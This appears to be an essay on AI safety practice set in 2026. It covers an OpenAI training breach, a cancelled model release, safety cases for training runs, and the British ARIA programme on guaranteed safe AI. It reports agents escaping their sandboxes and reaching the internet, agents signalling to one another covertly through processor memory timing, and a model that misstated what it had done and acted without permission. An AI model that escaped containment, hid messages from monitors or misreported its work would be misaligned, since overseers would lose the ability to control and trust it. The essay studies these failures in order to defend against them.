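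Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff could hardly have established that on 27 June, since the activity was real. If the rule had applied to that alert, it would probably have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the breach.

### A release that tests stopped

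Testing worked better for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The company cancelled the release in September because of what its researchers had found in internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to press on without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

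Testers who compare a model with its predecessor can recognise a decline without defining how honest a model must be. But the standard can fall over time, because each model is compared only with the one before it. If a test detects only drops of five points or more, five successive releases could each lose four points and pass, leaving the last 20 points worse than the model before the first release.

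The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also common enough to show up in testing. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances, or hid what it was doing, might have passed. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had given some of its staff access to another model, built for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this small trial in real work revealed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and later restored limited use.

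### What the delays cost

OpenAI paused much of its work while it repaired its safeguards. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the training stage that strengthens whatever behavior earns a model high scores on tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August measures: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The September pause followed another escape, in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports when the September pause ended.

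| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| The research model behind most of the breach | Stopped on 25 July |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models, after the September escape | Until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled |

OpenAI wrote in August that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the new controls as a substantial overhead on training that would continue after the pauses ended. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so two weeks was about half the time between the two models. Stopping a single evaluation on 27 June would almost certainly have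 been far less disruptive.

OpenAI's rivals were not obliged to wait. In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Axios notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Fox and Sotala had warned about this competitive pressure in 2013.

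By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing others, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. It later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

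The withdrawn pledge shows how hard it is for one company to promise in advance to stop. It is weaker evidence of what companies will do, since both companies later held back work without having promised to. But those delays were all short, and a developer that needed a year to make a design safe would face a much harder choice.

### The parts of a safety case

The incidents also made OpenAI reconsider what it should be able to show before it trains or tests a model. It turned to the *safety case*, a structured argument of the kind Waymo uses to decide when its cars are ready. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

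A safety case has a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step of the argument, and a list of assumptions. The evidence can include proofs, tests, audits and past experience.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model, as offered to the public over the next six months, cannot break into a company network that has standard protections unless an expert helps. A bare outline of the safety case might look like this.

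| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every break-in of this kind includes a certain difficult stage | Specialists' study of past attacks | No new shortcut avoids that stage |
| The model cannot complete that stage | No success in 300 attempts on practice networks | The practice networks are easier than real ones |
| The model was trying | Training it on correct solutions did not raise its score | This training would have exposed deliberate failure |
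| Users cannot get more out of the model than the testers did | Testers had the best tools available and plenty of time | No much better tools appear within six months |

The 300 failed attempts alone do not establish the claim, because by the 3/n rule the success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried 70 times would have about an even chance of succeeding. The case is stronger because the practice networks are easier to attack than real ones. If the model never succeeds even with weakened defences and helpful hints, it is probably far from succeeding against normal defences without hints. This gives the developer a margin similar to an engineer's safety factor, which is otherwise hard to find in AI.

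Writing down the assumptions shows critics what to check. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the four assumptions, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 81%. If one failed, the claim might still be true, but the safety case would no longer support it.

An argument that a model is unable to do a certain harm also stops working once the model becomes able to do it. The developer then has to argue that safeguards would stop the model or that it would not attempt the harm. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* takes the first approach for models in training. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment at that stage, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment as models gain wider access.

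A safety case for the July evaluation would have included the claim that agents could not reach the internet. That claim would have depended on two assumptions, that the software service was secure and that agents working on separate tasks would not help one another. By 7 July OpenAI had evidence against both. Writing the case might have led someone to ask about these assumptions, but only if the team that had seen the messages in May had told the people writing it.

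### What OpenAI would require before a training run

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

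The documentation has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. For training, people and AI agents should review the tasks and repair those that reward cheating. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they would halt the run. The software that scores the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless, and monitors that rely on it would lose their value.

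To test containment, the developer should repeatedly use versions of the model still in training to attack its own sandbox and every service the model can reach. This would address the weakness in OpenAI's earlier tests, because the attacker would be about as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain. The developer should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

OpenAI wants monitoring systems that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and it wants a run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Checking the alerts could take a lot of work. Suppose a run produces a million agent sessions a day, one of them dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000. Staff would receive about 100 false alarms a day along with the real one. At 20 minutes each, the false alarms would take about 33 hours of staff time a day to check.

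Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would decide whether a safety case is good enough. Someone other than the case's author writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. If a new problem, such as the discovery of a security hole, undermines the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish what it found.

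OpenAI was already implementing these rules internally when it published them. The required evidence comes from tests, reviews and monitoring, so the approach belongs mostly to the flaw-finding side of the older dispute. But a developer could add a proof wherever it had one, for instance about the program that controls an agent's network access.

### Bias and omissions

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has criticised safety cases for this reason and wants analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe.

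In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the work on the plane's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

OpenAI's dissenting report directly addresses this problem, and resembles the "red" team that Ord and colleagues recommend for risk assessments. How much it helps depends on how often dissenters find a serious flaw when there is one. OpenAI could measure this by planting known errors in practice safety cases and counting how many the dissenters catch, as researchers do with flaws planted in models. The dissenter also works for the same company, and may want the model to succeed as much as the safety case's author does.

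Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a bad run, but they also stop good ones. If each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a sound run, the company will lose or delay about 27% of its sound runs. Reviewers will know this, and pressure from competitors may make them reluctant to use their vetoes. Mowshowitz would go further than OpenAI and also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

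An honest safety case can also leave out the danger that matters. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* raises this objection to the companies' broader safety policies, which list worrying scenarios and the warning signs to watch for. MIRI argues that no such list will be complete, and that a system unlike anything before it could do things nobody could have expected. It wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines. He thinks following them fully would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

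The July incident supports this objection, since OpenAI had not expected agents on separate tasks to organise themselves. The best reply is that some safeguards work without a complete list of dangers. Cutting a training system off from the internet limits what agents can do to other companies, whatever their reasons for trying. OpenAI adopted this policy for frontier training and gives its agents an offline copy of web material instead. But estimating the total risk, as MIRI wants, is no easier than completing the list, because the estimate must include the same unforeseen dangers.

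Engadget reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack the new isolation arrangement, they escaped from the virtual machines meant to confine them. They also found a way to send one another hidden signals through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added checks for the hidden signals. This was a success for flaw-finding, because the company found the holes through a deliberate search rather than another breach. But a safety case written shortly before the search would have overstated how well the system was isolated, and a proof that left out timing would have missed the hidden signals.

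### Applying the same rules to rivals

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its work, and it acknowledged in "Managing frontier AI risk" that its new requirements were slowing its releases. That gives it an interest in getting its competitors to accept similar rules. Mowshowitz reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

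InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a further proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of ability. At the first such level, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The company said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had gone ahead without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common rules would remove this disadvantage, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

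It would also be hard to agree when a model had reached a given level. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without passing the agreed level. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, so a rival would have to trust OpenAI about when the rules began to apply.

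## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and the British programme that funded it

A safety case can draw on any mixture of tests, audits and judgement. Some researchers want a stricter standard, under which a developer would have to quantify the risk, for example by setting an upper limit on the chance of serious harm, and derive the figure in a way that others can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system that meets this standard *guaranteed safe*. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and Sanjit Seshia, who had asked in 2017 how anyone could specify a pedestrian in pixels. They think developers could plausibly meet the standard and still compete with rivals who offer no guarantee. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a programme based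 on similar ideas with £59 million, and David Dalrymple was its first director.

### The three parts and their levels

A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the AI's outputs, and Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about their effects.

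The proposal requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The requirements for the guarantee are looser. A developer can prove that the system meets the specification for every input, or prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, the developer may estimate that limit with a method that converges on the right answer given more computing. Such an estimate is much weaker than a theorem, because the computing has to stop at some point and the estimate may still be wrong when it does.

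Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions are implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges rely on intuition |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI |
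| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
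| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

The two scales are separate, and parts of the same system can be at different levels. An engineer might have an exact model of a car's sensors but only a rough model of the people around the car.

Engineers already write level 3 specifications for robots and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. A specification could forbid only advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

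### Choosing settings for a power grid

Suppose an AI decides how much electricity a local power station should generate over the next hour. The area also has a wind farm, and it imports whatever else it needs along a line that can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). If g is the power station's output, then

import = demand − wind − g.

The world model consists of this equation and a forecast that demand will be between 480 and 520 MW and wind power between 60 and 100 MW. The specification is that the import never exceeds 100 MW.

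The AI proposes a setting of 340 MW. The verifier checks the worst case, which is the highest demand with the least wind, and calculates an import of 520 − 60 − 340 = 120 MW. It rejects the proposal and reports that case as a counterexample. The AI then proposes 365 MW, which lowers the worst-case import to 95 MW. The verifier accepts this setting, and the proof covers every combination of demand and wind within the forecast. If the AI doesn't find an acceptable setting in time, the station can use a simple fallback that engineers have already verified.

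As with the program that blocks unapproved payments, nobody has to examine the AI, and the guarantee would hold even if the AI were trying to overload the line. This is the framework's main attraction, because people have to understand the power grid rather than the neural network.

The guarantee adds to the operator's costs. The verifier accepts no setting below 360 MW, while an operator who planned only for the middle of the forecast, with demand at 500 MW and wind at 80 MW, could choose 320 MW. If local power costs £20 more per megawatt-hour than imported power, the extra 40 MW costs £800 an hour. A narrower forecast, with demand between 490 and 510 MW and wind between 70 and 90 MW, would halve that cost but would be more likely to be wrong.

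For a controller that adjusts the grid every second, engineers may prefer to prove a property of the controller itself. Suppose each adjustment removes at least a fifth of any deviation from the grid's target frequency, while disturbances add at most 0.05 hertz each second. If the deviation starts at 0.25 hertz or less, then a second later it will be at most 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 hertz. By induction, it never exceeds 0.25 hertz.

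The range of 0.25 hertz serves here as a *certificate*, a mathematical object that implies the desired property and is much easier to check than to find. On a real grid, the certificate may be so complicated that people have to train a neural network to find it. Nora Ammann, who took over the ARIA programme from Dalrymple, considers this approach promising. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, she notes that directly proving that a neural controller keeps a grid stable may not be feasible. Even with a certificate, somebody still has to prove that the controller removes a fifth of every deviation, and current verifiers can prove such things only about fairly small networks.

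### Why red-teaming gives no number

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a red team can find dangerous behaviour but can't put a limit on how much of it remains. OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone might have given a model a secret trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Attackers may also be better than the red team at finding dangerous inputs.

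Random testing can estimate a failure rate, but only if the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that they will for long, partly because powerful AI will change the circumstances in which people use it. In one example, they overstate what testing can show. They suggest that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that failed on average once every million miles would still have a 37% chance of such a record.

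The argument is sound for a red team of unknown skill. But audits with planted flaws can measure a team's skill, if natural flaws resemble planted ones. A guarantee based on a world model depends on a similar assumption, that the model resembles the world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that experiments could provide part of the case for safety. They expect world models to become necessary only for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to some degree.

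They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. As in the 2019 exchange, though, the comparison supports the need for understanding, not for machine-checked proof in particular.

### "The only path"

In 2023 two of the 17 authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AI. Defending it later in online discussions, Omohundro accepted testing for ordinary use but not against attackers. He expected AI to make skilled attacks common, so he thought every important piece of software and hardware would need a proof that no attacker of a specified kind could break it.

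Omohundro expected an untrusted AI to supply both the designs and the proofs. A small trusted program would check the proofs, much as Lean's checker later did for the Signal proof.

He also argued that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. He based this on Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from the one Vassilev applies to guardrails. Under this theorem, anything true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. But a system can be safe in the real world without being safe in every situation its model allows. In the grid example, a setting of 350 MW would be safe in an hour when demand was 500 MW and wind 80 MW. No proof of this exists, because the model also allows a demand of 520 MW and wind of 60 MW. The theorem also sets no limit on how long a proof might be.

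In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AI with human-level general abilities should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, so the comparison supports a numerical standard but not a requirement for proof. As evidence that proof is feasible, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as ordinary code, and researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. He calls this a toy example. The proof was also easier because addition has an exact definition.

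Omohundro's practical aims were narrower than the claim about controllable AI suggests. He mainly wanted to prove that AI could not exploit infrastructure such as software, computer chips and cryptography, and did not propose to detect bad intentions inside a large neural network. One critic replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, especially before provably safe systems were in place everywhere. His argument is strong against relying on tests alone when attackers are capable, but it doesn't justify the word "only", because it doesn't rule out controlling AI through some combination of containment, monitoring and limited access.

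### Guarantees about an uncertain world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about what AI does in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules, and even if they did, a prover would need better data about the starting conditions than anyone can collect. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

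Omohundro disagreed about physics, pointing out that existing theories describe everything in ordinary human experience, away from extremes such as black holes. A critic replied that nobody can use the fundamental theory to work out how water freezes under pressure without relying on experiments. Engineers instead use approximations that suit one problem and fail on others. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

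Their main reply to such doubts is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. They calculate that the system then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For the grid, if demand or wind leaves the forecast range in one hour out of 10,000, the guarantee for a year of 8,760 hours is only 42%. A 99% guarantee would require the forecast to be wrong at most once in about 870,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take about 300 years of hourly records without an exception.

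An operator could avoid some of this by using limits that hold for physical reasons. Wind power can't fall below zero, so a model that allowed for it dropping to zero would never be wrong about the minimum. But the power station would then have to generate at least 420 MW, which would cost another £1,200 an hour. The limit on demand would still be an estimate, and an attacker might be able to push demand above it, perhaps by switching on thousands of hacked heaters at once.

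Dickson is therefore right that the final guarantee is an estimate. The proof is still useful because it reduces the question of whether the AI will overload the line to how far demand and wind can vary, and grid operators have long records of both. As with Mitra's driverless cars, people have to measure less, and what they measure stays the same when someone replaces the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can't be very dangerous unless it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety model has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own knowledge of the world might also be in a form that no person can audit.

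Their better point is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. But a written safety case also makes them explicit, without needing a theorem.

### An honest designer and a dishonest one

Omohundro thought Dickson's phrase "rough approximations" undersold engineering. Engineers have rules for designing bridges, and bridges that follow them often stand for a very long time. One could write these rules in Lean and require an AI to prove that its designs follow them. Anyone could then check a design without relying on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt.

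A critic objected that such rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. This is a serious problem for a scheme that treats the designer as untrusted, because the designer might exploit loopholes in the rules. People would have to search for those loopholes before a proof that a design follows the rules could provide much protection.

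The same discussion covered the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and struck one of its piers. A critic asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would not lose power. Modelling the ship at the level of basic physics is impossible, and a model based on its circuit diagram would leave out the possibility that the power source fails. A proof would cover only the failures that somebody had thought to list. Omohundro replied that the aim is to limit the likelihood of failures and the damage they do, and asked why the ship had no anchor that dropped automatically and no tugboats guiding it. These precautions seem sensible, but nobody would need a proof to adopt them.

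### Where the difficulty goes

Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks formal verification is useful but overrated, objects that a language model's weights are far beyond what verification tools can handle. This is a strong objection to proofs about the network itself, but a much weaker one when the verifier checks only the outputs, as it does with the power station's settings.

He also objects that the framework only moves the problem, because a developer who can't show that an AI is safe would instead have to show that a world model is accurate, which may be no easier. He would rather developers spent that time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

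Moving the problem helps if it is easier to solve in its new form. The grid model is one equation and two ranges, which engineers can check far more easily than a neural network. A model of how people respond to a chatbot's advice would be at least as hard to check as the chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a whole set of possible human actions and the verifier could check them all, which avoids having to predict people exactly. But if the model allows people to do almost anything, the verifier may reject nearly every useful action by the AI, as Seshia found with cautious models of traffic.

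Hatfield-Dodds's clearest example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require machines for making DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Another critic made a similar point about software. Proving that a program resists attack requires understanding that program, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database also requires understanding every database it might contact. Predicting what a piece of DNA will do in a human body is harder still.

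Omohundro replied that judging which DNA sequences are safe is not among the first uses he has in mind, though he thinks proof might help with it someday, so he concedes the objection for now. A more modest specification would be easier to meet because it wouldn't require a complete theory of biology. For example, engineers could try to prove that a machine never makes a sequence on a list of known dangers, or never runs without a licensed user's approval. The first proof wouldn't rule out a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and the second wouldn't stop a licensed user with bad intentions.

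### Competing with machine learning

Some advocates of proof want AI to write conventional software that people can verify, and want that software used instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written verified software but doubts that it could replace general AI. He expects machine learning to remain better at the tasks it does best, so developers who gave it up would be uncompetitive. AI has since made proofs about ordinary code much easier to produce, but this doesn't help with tasks that nobody can write code for.

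The guaranteed safe framework partly avoids this objection because it allows any kind of AI to propose an action. A neural network that is good at balancing grids can keep most of its advantage, losing only some of it to the verifier's caution and delays. This works for outputs such as settings, designs and code, if people can specify what makes them safe. It doesn't yet work for open-ended conversation, which is a large part of what language model companies sell.

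Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it unrealistic to rely on AI remaining just a tool. Once a developer releases a tool AI, somebody can ask it which action would be best, send the answer to a robot to carry out, and repeat. A verifier between the AI and the robot could block unsafe actions, but the person connecting them may prefer to leave it out. The framework therefore depends on people with powerful AI choosing to use a verifier or being required to.

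### What ARIA planned and what it cancelled

In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple had proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs before the 17 authors published their framework. ARIA wanted to use the combination to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Its Safeguarded AI programme began work in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It was to develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, train AI to use them, and then apply the result in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials.

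ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* projects includes 22 theory projects from universities, research institutes and independent researchers. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications and certificates. In April 2025 ARIA also announced funding for nine teams working on applications with quantitative guarantees, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

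Later that year, shortly before it was due to choose a recipient, ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for the machine-learning work and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have rejected every applicant. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

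ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was to show that people could use AI through a verified service much less risky than a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

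These changes show how hard it is to introduce a safety constraint that rivals can ignore, which was Fox and Sotala's concern in 2013. A gatekeeper restricts only the people who use it. A grid operator has its own reasons to install one, because it would suffer from an overload. A company that sells a chatbot has much less reason to, especially if customers can get similar abilities elsewhere without the restrictions. The theory projects continued, so the changes don't show that the mathematics failed.

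### Proofs with a red team attached

The new plan builds on HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by a red team. The systems attacked included a helicopter that carries a crew. In May 2026 ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for similar work using AI. If both this and the £18 million came out of the original £59 million, ARIA has moved nearly two-thirds of the programme's budget to new purposes.

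Each team has about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and typically two to four people. In each eight-week cycle, the team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. The funding is one of Britain's main investments in proof, but ARIA included the red team because a specification can be incomplete and an assumption can fail in use.

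ARIA also estimates in the call that only 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on the behaviour of code alone. These proofs don't address the rest, which involves things like tricking employees or tampering with suppliers.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include software to contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

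In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme from the research area named after Dalrymple's 2023 document into a broader one called *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, which also includes the Scaling Trust programme. The move was mainly administrative. ARIA said in a note added to Dalrymple's document that the original remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected. The important changes of direction came with the two earlier cancellations.

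### No comparison with an unconstrained system

Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports a demonstration of a safeguarded AI performing as well as an unconstrained one. The most detailed results on the programme page come from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now testing solutions with industrial partners, but ARIA gives no figures for how well the solutions perform.

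The cancelled round of physical applications would have been a natural place to make the comparison. For the grid, researchers could run a safeguarded system and an unconstrained one on the same historical data, then compare their costs and how often each overloads a line. The cybersecurity projects can show whether verified software survives attack and how much it costs to build. They will provide much less evidence about whether an AI that has to prove its actions safe can do a job as well as one that doesn't.
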